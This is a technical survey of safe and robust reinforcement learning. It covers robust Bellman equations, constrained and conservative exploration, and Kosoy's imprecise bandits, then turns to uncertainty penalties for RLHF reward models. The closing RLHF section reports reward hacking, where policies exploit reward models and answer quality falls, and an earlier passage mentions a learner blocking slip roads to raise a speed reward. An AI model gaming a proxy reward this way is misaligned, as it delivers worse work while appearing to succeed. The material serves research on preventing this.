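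The planner must assign this picture a reward, but real play cannot determine what the reward should be because the picture never occurs. Even a reward function that is perfect in the real game could give the picture any value. If it gives 0, firing at the centre appears to lose a point and gain nothing, so the ship never fires. If it gives 20, the ship plays correctly even though the picture is wrong. A planner that is pessimistic about every unfamiliar picture would therefore not fire, much as the robot avoids the closed gate.

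Talvitie suggests running the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. If $s_t$ is the real state at step $t$ and $z_t$ the model's state, the average error in the value of a simulated course of action over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\right|,$$

where $R$ is the real reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. Earlier bounds charged the largest possible reward error whenever the model predicted the wrong state. The new bound charges nothing for a wrong state with the right reward, so the learner can improve its plans by fitting $\hat R$ to the states that its own model generates. The theorem applies to deterministic worlds and to simulated actions that do not depend on the current state, such as random ones. Talvitie reports that learning the reward in this way can greatly improve play with a flawed model.

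### The worst case over a set of transition models

Even a perfect model of the training world may be wrong where the learner is eventually used. The doctor's program might learn in one hospital and then treat patients in another. To prepare for this, the designers can choose a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state for each state and action. The robust Bellman equation then computes values backwards from the last step:

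$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

This calculation is correct if an adversary can choose the worst distribution separately for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses the set of all distributions within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. The adversary can then move up to $\rho$ of the probability from some next states to others. Each set is also a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions.

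Suppose a treatment earns 0.2 this month. Next month the patient has recovered with probability 0.7, is stable with probability 0.2, or is in intensive care with probability 0.1. These states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The ordinary value of the treatment is

$$0.2 + 0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.0.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary lowers the value most by moving a probability of 0.1 from recovery to intensive care. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the value falls to 0.9.

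This deduction of 0.1 stays the same as data accumulate, unlike a bandit learner's margin, which shrinks. With data from a million patients in the first hospital, the learner could estimate the three probabilities better, but it still wouldn't know how far the second hospital differs from the first. A learner can therefore add an optimistic bonus for scarce data while also subtracting a permanent amount for changes in the world.

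### Optimism against an adversary

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) introduces RH-UCRL, an algorithm that is both optimistic and pessimistic. The motivating example is a car's braking system, which has to work on any road. The next state is $f(s, a, \bar a)$ plus random noise, where $a$ is the action of the brakes and $\bar a$ is the action of an adversary that sets the road conditions. The learner estimates $f$ from data, with a margin of error. It is optimistic about $f$ because more driving will narrow that margin, and pessimistic about the road because roads will keep varying however well the learner knows $f$.

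Each episode has four steps:

1. The learner works out how to value any pair of braking and road policies, once under the most favourable $f$ within the margin and once under the least favourable.
2. It chooses the braking policy with the highest optimistic value against the worst road policy.
3. It chooses the road policy that gives this braking policy the lowest pessimistic value.
4. It runs both on the real system, updates its estimate of $f$ and resets the system.

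After the last episode, the algorithm returns the braking policy with the highest pessimistic value among those it has tried. Suppose that on the worst road gentle braking is worth between 0.5 and 0.6, and pulsed braking between 0.2 and 0.9. The algorithm tries pulsed braking next, on the kind of road where it might be worth only 0.2. If training stopped before that test, the algorithm would return gentle braking, provided it had already tried that policy.

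Robust regret is the total shortfall in worst-case value compared with the best robust policy. Over $T$ episodes it is at most of order

$$C^H \beta_T^H H^{3/2}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}.$$

Here $\Gamma_T$ measures how much uncertainty the learner can encounter in $T$ episodes, $\beta_T$ scales the margin, and $C$ depends on how abruptly the dynamics, the policies and the margin can change. For a standard linear model, the bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$ times a power of $\log T$. It becomes very loose in long episodes because $H$ appears as an exponent. If $C = 2$, $C^H$ alone is about a thousand for 10 steps and a million for 20.

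The theorem requires calibration, meaning that the true $f$ stays within the margins. It also assumes that the learner can solve the planning problem in step 2 exactly, which is hard even when $f$ is known. The guarantee covers how well the final policy withstands bad roads, not the safety of training. Training therefore requires a place where someone can create an icy road on purpose and a failed stop does no lasting damage.

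Curi and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated robots, with neural networks as the models and policies. After training, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. RH-UCRL had clearly better worst-case results than the other methods, although no method had the best average results on every robot. In the task of balancing an inverted pendulum, only RH-UCRL's policy withstood the new adversary. One variant, whose adversary did not explore, learned to keep the pendulum upright during training but failed this test. The two rival robust methods did poorly even with 1,000 training episodes, five times as many as RH-UCRL had.

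Exploring on the adversary's behalf mattered less in a second set of tests, in which the adversary interfered with the robot's actions. The variants that did not explore deliberately did better than in the first set, possibly because the interference made the robot try new actions anyway.

### When the worst case never occurs in training

RH-UCRL can try out the adversary's moves, but Lu and colleagues study a learner that acts only in the training world and must calculate the worst case without experiencing it. They first prove that this restriction can make learning impossible.

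In their example, the learner starts in a good state that earns 1 at every step, and in training it never leaves. After deployment, it might fall into a bad state that earns nothing. One of two actions there is much more likely to lead back to the good state, but training gives the learner no evidence about which. Suppose an episode has three steps, the two actions would succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in training, and $\rho = 0.1$. The wrong choice then lowers the worst-case value by 0.08. The learner can only guess, so in at least one of the two possible worlds it loses at least 0.04 per episode on average, or at least 40 over 1,000 episodes and 400 over 10,000.

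In longer versions of the problem, the regret grows in proportion to $\rho HK$. Optimism does not help, because no action in training leads to the bad state. Even if the learner could reach that state, it might do so too rarely. With a $2^{-H}$ chance per episode and 30 steps in each episode, the learner would see the state about once in a billion episodes. For this reason, Lu and colleagues reject an earlier claim of $\sqrt{K}$ regret for worlds in which every state is reachable, and they identify an error in its proof. A simulator that could start the learner in the bad state would solve the problem.

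Learning becomes possible if the worst state has a worst-case value of zero whatever the learner does, for example because an episode that reaches it cannot recover. The learner then needs to avoid that state but doesn't need to learn how to act in it. This makes it easier to handle than a bad state with an unknown way out, at least when every training episode starts afresh. In stock control, such a state could represent a system that has failed after the backlog of orders passes a limit. Lu and colleagues prove a guarantee for problems with such a state but report no experiment.

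Their algorithm, OPROVI-TV, estimates the training world's probabilities by counting. It then applies the robust Bellman equation with a bonus for scarce data and follows the policy with the highest resulting value. The adversary's minimum stays inside the calculation and the optimistic bonus comes on top. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the robust regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\,H^2SAK},$$

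apart from logarithms. When $\rho = 0$, this matches the best possible rate for ordinary learning. Preparing for larger changes makes the problem easier. With 100 steps per episode, increasing $\rho$ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about ten. The reason is that a stronger adversary narrows the gap between the best and worst values, so the learner has less to find out. It is also aiming for a lower reward.

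Later work looks for other conditions under which this kind of learning is possible. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) uses a coefficient $C_{vr}$ to measure how much more often the agent visits a state in the worst-case world than in the training world. In one of its settings, the regret grows as $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$ for large $K$, though another factor in the bound can be exponential in the length of an episode. If the worst case leads to states that training almost never reaches, $C_{vr}$ is very large and the bound is too loose to be of much use. *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) also aim for low robust regret, the second for problems with too many states to count separately.

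*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* motivates this goal by the need to control the risk of worst-case outcomes during learning. Robust regret is only loosely related to that risk, because it adds up losses over all episodes. A regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes could mean a loss of 0.01 in every episode, or a loss of 1 in each of 100 disastrous episodes and none in the rest. Preventing the disasters requires a limit on the loss in each episode.

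### Keeping harm below a limit

In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner receives a reward and observes a separate cost, such as side effects. It seeks the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost per episode is at most $\tau$. Earlier algorithms were optimistic about both quantities, and their total excess cost could grow as fast as their regret. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes the learner optimistic about the reward and pessimistic about the cost. The table compares the paper's two algorithms, whose names begin with OptPess, with two earlier ones.

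| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Total excess cost | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $\sqrt{K}$ | grows as $\sqrt{K}$ | only the limit |
| C-UCRL | $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps | none | all transition probabilities |
| OptPess-LP | $\sqrt{K}$ | none | a policy strictly below the limit |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | $\sqrt{K}$ | bounded for all $K$ | the cost of some such policy, but not the policy |

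The guarantees hold with a high probability that the designers choose. The benchmark for regret is the best policy that respects the limit.

OptPess-LP adds a margin for scarce data to both the estimated reward, which makes it optimistic, and the estimated cost, which makes it pessimistic. At first it uses only the known safe policy, until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit $\tau$. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau$.

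Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the usual drug has a true cost of 0.2 and a pessimistic cost of 0.25. A new drug has an estimated cost of 0.4 with a margin of 0.3, so its pessimistic cost is 0.7 and the learner cannot give it to everyone. But it can choose between the drugs at random, with up to a 56% chance of prescribing the new one, because the pessimistic cost of that mixture is 0.5. The results narrow the margin, and if it falls to 0.1 while the estimate stays at 0.4, the learner can prescribe the new drug to every patient.

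The slack between the safe policy's cost $c^0$ and the limit is what makes exploration possible. If the usual drug already had a cost of 0.5, the learner could not try anything that might be worse. The leading term of the regret bound is

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

apart from logarithms, so halving the slack doubles it. For a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 1, this term exceeds the largest possible loss until about 50 million episodes have passed. The result shows that caution about cost does not have to stop the learning, but it does not promise quick learning.

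OptPess-PrimalDual is for designers who know that a safe policy exists and know its cost, but do not have the policy itself. It is optimistic about the cost too, but compensates by tightening the limit at first and gradually relaxing it. Its total excess cost stays below a fixed bound however long it runs, but in the same small problem that bound is about 500 million, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the maximum cost of an episode is 10. Total excess cost also lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, so bounding it does not limit the harm in any single episode.

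*DOPE* (Bura and colleagues, 2021) adds a second kind of optimism. It searches jointly over policies and the transition models within the margins, and chooses the pair with the best estimated objective among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. In the first episodes the margins may be so wide that no pair meets the limit, so DOPE, like OptPess-LP, starts with a known safe policy.

Even a guarantee of no excess cost applies only to the expected cost. If a mistake has a cost of 1 and happens in one episode in a thousand, it adds only 0.001 to the expected cost, so the learner may accept it even if the mistake is fatal. Designers can set a lower limit or give the mistake a much higher cost, but only if they have foreseen it. The learner also has to observe the cost. If the program records nausea but not liver damage, being more pessimistic about the recorded cost does not protect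 against liver damage.

### Never falling far below a baseline

Designers who cannot write down a cost function may still have a policy that works acceptably. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) describes a company that wants to improve its current strategy, the baseline, without losing much in the meantime. At every point, the learner's total expected reward must be at least $1-\alpha$ times what the baseline would have earned. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also assumes that the learner knows the baseline's performance, which the company can often estimate from past data.

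Before each decision, an ordinary optimistic algorithm proposes an action. The learner takes it only if the constraint would hold even if the action turned out badly, and otherwise follows the baseline. Each round of following the baseline adds to a budget that the learner can risk later.

In the earlier example, the safe option gives 0.5 and the untried option is worth between 0.2 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner takes the safe option five times. In the sixth round it can try the other option, because even the worst result would give a total of $2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7$, exactly 90% of the baseline's 3. It observes 0.8 and stays with the new option. Its five cautious rounds lose 1.5 in total relative to the better option, whereas a pessimistic learner that never tries that option loses 300 over 1,000 rounds. With $\alpha = 0$, the learner could never try the new option.

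With many states, returning to the baseline may not undo a mistake. Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that exploration can lead to a state that the baseline would never have entered and where even the baseline does badly. The learner must therefore allow for where the new policy may leave it, as well as for the reward of the next action, which is all a bandit learner has to consider. If the new policy might leave the learner in a bad state it can't escape, no budget is large enough to cover the loss.

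*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) extends the idea to learners without an explicit model of the world. The learner has to evaluate a new policy using data collected by other policies, so the baseline must already explore enough. A very cautious baseline is therefore a safe starting point, but it provides little evidence to justify switching to a new policy.

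A constraint on total reward also lets the learner offset one very bad episode with rewards from earlier ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by requiring the expected reward in every episode to be at most slightly below the baseline's. The learner can still try a riskier policy by randomising. If a new policy might earn 0.5 less than the baseline and the permitted loss is 0.05, the learner can use the new policy with a probability of 10% and the baseline otherwise. The limit again applies to an average, so a patient who receives the worse treatment bears the whole loss.

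A baseline constraint guards against a drop in the reward that the learner observes. A conservative learner rewarded for average speed, as in the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, would count blocking the slip roads as an improvement on human driving. Each episode of blocked roads would add to its budget for further exploration.

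## The case for learning imprecise models of the world

RH-UCRL and OPROVI-TV guard against a range of conditions that their designers fix in advance. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in learning theory, argues that the learner should learn the right range itself. A drug may cause nausea in a given patient with a stable probability, which trials can reveal. But doctors' reactions to a program's advice may follow no stable pattern, because doctors change their habits as they get used to the advice. Kosoy thinks each of the learner's hypotheses should be a set of probability distributions, narrower where the world is more predictable, and that the learner should never assign a probability to reactions like the doctors'.

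### A bet on an unknown urn

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the decision rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from one of the urns has the chosen colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they value both bets on the second urn less. No single probability explains this. If red has probability $q$ in the second urn, the two bets are worth $100q$ and $100(1-q)$. These add up to 100, so they cannot both be worth less than 50, the value of each bet on the first urn.

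A credal set, the closed convex set of distributions mentioned earlier, does explain it. Suppose a person knows only that the share of red balls lies between 0.3 and 0.7. In the worst case for a bet on red, the share is 0.3 and the bet is worth 30. In the worst case for a bet on black, the share is 0.7 and the bet is again worth 30. The bets on the first urn are worth 50. In general, the person picks the action that solves

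$$\max_a\ \min_{P \in \kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_P[r(a,b)],$$

where $\kappa$ is the credal set, $b$ is the unknown outcome and $r$ is the reward. This is the maximin rule again, applied to expected values. Randomising can help here too. A person who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the guaranteed value rises from 30 to 50.

The puzzle shows how people choose, which doesn't settle how a learner should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), such models have a long history, but they also have critics. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard objects to the extreme version, in which a person with no evidence lets the probability range from 0 to 1. One of her arguments is that this rules out learning from experience in certain cases. For example, a set that contains every possible prior always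 contains some that the evidence so far hardly changes, so the range never narrows.

Kosoy's learner can avoid this problem because it considers many hypotheses, each imprecise about only part of the world. Data can rule out a whole hypothesis, even if they never narrow the range within one.

### Learning which set is right

In an imprecise bandit, a hypothesis $H$ gives each arm $x$ a credal set $H(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. A hypothesis is true if the outcome always comes from some distribution in its set for the chosen arm. In each round an adversary picks that distribution, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified and need not be a real opponent.

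One of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The patient may have any of three symptoms. Studies give a formula for how the doses affect the first symptom, with one unknown number for each patient. A similar formula, with four unknown numbers, gives the probability of the third symptom given which of the other two occurred. The second symptom depends on the patient's history in a way nobody understands. A hypothesis therefore fixes the five unknown numbers and allows any pattern for the second symptom.

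The learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. Such a person can guarantee an average reward of

$$V^* = \max_x\ \min_{P \in H(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

per round. Regret over $N$ rounds is $N V^*$ minus the learner's expected total reward, against the worst adversary that the true hypothesis permits.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst within it. Suppose that two hypotheses remain about the average rewards of two drugs:

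| Hypothesis | Usual drug | New drug | Best guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

The learner acts on hypothesis 1, which has the higher guaranteed reward, and prescribes the new drug. If the results average 0.4, it rejects hypothesis 1 and returns to the usual drug. If they average 0.7, both hypotheses still fit, but the learner already earns more than either guarantees, so it does not need to find out which is true. A learner that took the worst case over both hypotheses would compare 0.5 for the usual drug with 0.2 for the new one and never try the new drug.

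With many hypotheses, IUCB keeps playing the same arm until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the remaining set. It then deletes the hypotheses that fit the average badly and makes a new optimistic choice. Apart from logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with $N$, its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\, \sqrt{N}.$$

Here $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, and $D_W$ is the number of independent conditions that each hypothesis places on the average outcome. The parameter $R$ resembles a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify errors. $S$ is the sine of the angle at which these conditions cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. If the angle is small, a slight error about the conditions can change the worst outcome a lot. The bound does not depend on the number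 of arms, so there can be infinitely many. Kosoy also shows that the regret can grow as slowly as $\log N$ if a clear gap separates the hypotheses that recommend different arms.

These results require each hypothesis to fix certain averages exactly. Many natural beliefs are looser, such as the belief that a drug helps at least 60% of patients. Kosoy constructs hypotheses in $D$ dimensions that come very close to simple inequalities, and proves that every learner's regret then grows at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With $D = 21$ that is $N^{0.9}$, which is close to the linear regret of not learning at all.

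### Models that predict only part of the world

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to problems with many states. They observe that an exact model of the physical world would need far more states than any learner could handle. A household robot might predict objects quite well with fixed probabilities, but not the people around it, who may also change their behaviour in response to the robot. A learner with imprecise hypotheses can manage without a full model of these people if one of its hypotheses has sets wide enough to contain whatever they do, yet narrow enough to guide its choices.

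Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, first predicts the outcome of every action. In one version of the calculation, the learner then chooses a probability distribution $p$ over actions to make the following quantity small for every hypothesis $M$:

$$V_M - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[\hat f(a)] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(a) \to M(a))\big].$$

$V_M$ is the best reward that $M$ guarantees, $\hat f(a)$ is the predicted reward of action $a$, and $\gamma$ is a weight. $D$ measures how far the predicted distribution $\hat M(a)$ lies outside the set $M(a)$, and is zero if the distribution is inside. When the prediction fits $M$, the learner has to expect a reward close to $V_M$. When it doesn't fit, the learner can accept a lower reward, because the outcome helps show whether the prediction or $M$ is wrong.

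The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits, if the hypothesis is true, whenever the market's predictions fall outside the hypothesis's sets. The algorithm chooses the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. This prevents any bettor from winning indefinitely, which limits how wrong the predictions can be. With a million hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure, the total squared error over all rounds is at most about 17.5, however long the learner runs.

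That is not quite enough, because a prediction can lie inside the true hypothesis's set and still be too high. For example, the true hypothesis might guarantee at least 0.7 from an arm that gives a reward of 0.8, while the market's prediction stays at 0.9. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits from such overestimates, so the total overestimate grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

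In the linear setting of the 2024 thesis, the new method's regret bound is proportional to $D_Z$ instead of $D_Z^2$. The bound can still take a very long time to become informative. For the patient with three symptoms, Kosoy's estimates of $R$ and $S$ give a bound of about $540\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This exceeds the largest possible loss for nearly 300,000 monthly prescriptions, or 24,000 years. Data from other patients would not shorten this time, because the five unknown numbers differ from person to person.

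For decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T},$$

apart from logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Here each episode counts as one round, and the learner's choice in that round is a whole policy. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound becomes informative after about 500,000 episodes.

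The proof uses hypotheses that restrict the results of only one action in each state. For that action, the hypothesis sets a lower limit on the average of the reward plus a score for the next state. Any other action can have any result. For example, a hypothesis might be that if a stable patient takes the usual drug, this month's improvement plus the score for the patient's condition next month averages at least 0.6.

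Appel and Kosoy prove that these partial hypotheses are enough. Every full robust model has a partial counterpart that is true whenever the full model is, and a learner with low regret on the counterpart has low regret on the full model. This is because, if we take the full model's best cautious policy and score each state by its worst-case value, the resulting limits guarantee the same total reward as the full model. The learner therefore doesn't need to know most of what would happen if it acted differently. These hypotheses are inequalities, but the difficulty that Kosoy found does not arise here, where there are finitely many states and actions.

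### Is the guaranteed reward a high enough target?

A learner can meet Kosoy's benchmark and still miss an obvious opportunity. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give their agent two arms, each of which yields a reward of 1 with a probability that can change every round. The probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. It would do so even if the probabilities were 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second in every round, and its expected total reward over 1,000 rounds would then be 300 lower than if it had always picked the first arm.

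Aryal and colleagues think this is correct, because an adversary might make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched. But a learner can guard against that possibility without ignoring the evidence. Algorithms for adversarial bandits do nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight, even when rewards change arbitrarily. With $K$ arms, their regret over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt{KT}$, which is about 45 for two arms and 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Since the best arm in hindsight does at least as well as the second arm, such a learner also comes close to the guaranteed 0.4.

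With few arms, then, there is little reason to settle for the weaker benchmark. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) acknowledge in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that robust bandits, their name for imprecise bandits, reduce to adversarial bandits when the number of arms is finite.

The stronger benchmark is much harder to reach in large problems. With infinitely many arms, an adversarial bandit algorithm needs the reward to vary smoothly between arms. Kosoy gives the example of a city's traffic lights, where the reward may not vary smoothly because drivers might suddenly change their route once a red light lasts too long. For decision processes with many steps, Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. In such problems, the guaranteed reward may be the best target a learner can reach.

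This guarantee is also stronger than it seems, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If a drug always gives an average reward of 0.8, the hypotheses "at least 0.4" and "at least 0.7" are both true, so a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must earn nearly 0.7. Designers can raise this target by adding sharper hypotheses, although a larger class takes longer to learn. A sharper hypothesis also has to hold in every round. If the drug works less well each winter, "at least 0.7" is false and only the weaker guarantee remains.

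### What a computer can calculate

Neither the 2024 thesis nor the 2025 paper shows that the learner can do its calculations in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak describe a case in which it can. Each arm $x$ and each outcome $y$ is a point in a ball, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The learner gives each arm the score

$$\min_y\ \big[r(x,y) + \lambda\, p(x,y)\big],$$

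where $p(x,y)$ is small if the pair resembles what the learner has already observed, and $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt{T}$. It then plays the arm with the highest score. The minimum is the pessimistic part. The penalty makes the score optimistic, because a bad outcome lowers it much less if it is unlike anything seen so far.

The learner keeps playing the arm until the average outcome differs clearly from earlier observations, then updates $p$ and chooses again. Since it updates only about $\log T$ times, the regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and the running time is polynomial. A simpler version, which plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds, has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the simpler version's regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, working from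 their notes, found the improvement, and that they used language models to draft the proofs in the appendix. Because the result is so recent, it still needs independent checking.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape when the outcome is one item from a finite list. The patient with three symptoms is an example, with eight possible combinations each month. The calculation may still be feasible with only eight outcomes, but 30 symptoms would give over a billion. Letting the arms form a general polytope also makes the problem hard.

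In these cases, the best cautious action is hard to compute even given the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard, so a fast planner would not be a general solution. It is still an open question whether an efficient learner with $\sqrt{T}$ regret exists for robust decision processes.

### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first working implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Infra-Bayesianism is a broader theory, developed by Kosoy and Appel among others, of how to update imprecise beliefs. The agent holds a set of evaluators. Each has a probability distribution $\mu$, a weight $\lambda$ and a constant $b$, and values a plan with reward $f$ at

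$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

The agent uses the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some course of events, the constant keeps the reward the agent would have received in it. This preserves consistency between the agent's later choices and its original plan. The agent can also average over some possibilities with ordinary probabilities while taking the worst case over others.

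With a single evaluator, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner in four bandit problems, as the theory predicts. In the test with changing arms, it had a better worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one particular pair of reward probabilities. This comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have picked the same arm.

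They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses in advance whether the agent will take one box or two. One box always holds \$1. The other holds \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. However, it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the result is not evidence about learning or imprecise beliefs.

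The most informative test has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000, but in a safe world it never does. The reported results imply that this loss occurs in 1% of pulls and that each run has 100 pulls. The run continues after a loss, so the arm isn't strictly a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but plans for the worst case on whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

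| Risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. Bayesian agents that explored by Thompson sampling, acting as if a world drawn at random from their beliefs were the true one, did little better with the wrong prior. Their median regret was 595.2.

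The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the risk, and no better than one that was right. But a prior of 5% on the risk would have been enough to make the Bayesian agent cautious, even though 99% of the worlds were risky. Once it has identified the higher-reward arm, a Bayesian agent that gives risk a probability of $\alpha$ expects $0.7 - 10\alpha$ from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the higher-reward arm whenever $\alpha$ is above 4%.

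In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was almost the maximum of 40, so it chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls. It could not discover its mistake because the worse arm gives the same results in safe and risky worlds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and also note that the agent handles only small problems without states and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

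These experiments do not test the approach behind the regret bounds. IUCB would treat "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses and act on the safe one, because it guarantees 0.7 instead of 0.3. It would keep pulling the dangerous arm until evidence, probably a loss of 1,000, ruled out the safe hypothesis. The agent of Aryal and colleagues puts both possibilities in one hypothesis and assumes the worst, so it never learns if the world is safe. Designers who use imprecise models have to decide which uncertainties to represent as separate hypotheses, which the learner will explore, and which to put within a single hypothesis, where it will always assume the worst.

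## The case for penalising uncertain reward models in language model training

Developers of language models usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, rather than writing a reward function by hand. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy reward, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. Several researchers therefore propose lowering an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it.

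### From human comparisons to a reward

The usual name for this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, divide it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model $r$ so that the formula

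$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

matches their choices as closely as possible. An answer that scores 2 should beat an answer that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Finally the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

This last stage is online because the policy learns from answers it has just written, but the scores come from the reward model, not from people. An optimistic bandit learner corrects an overestimate by trying the arm, whereas a policy that tries an overrated answer gets the same inflated score again, much like the household robot in Everitt and colleagues' shower example.

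The reward model learned from answers typical of the fine-tuned model. As training changes the policy, its answers become less typical, and optimising for high scores favours those that the reward model overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known result by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They found that optimising too hard against a weaker reward model eventually lowers the gold score. Miao and colleagues also found that, with a standard reward model and no penalty, the quality of answers from four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4, fell markedly late in training. Reward hacking typically produces answers that are repetitive, miss the point of the question or are too cautious.

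*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons, because the comparisons come from the starting model rather than the policy that training produces.

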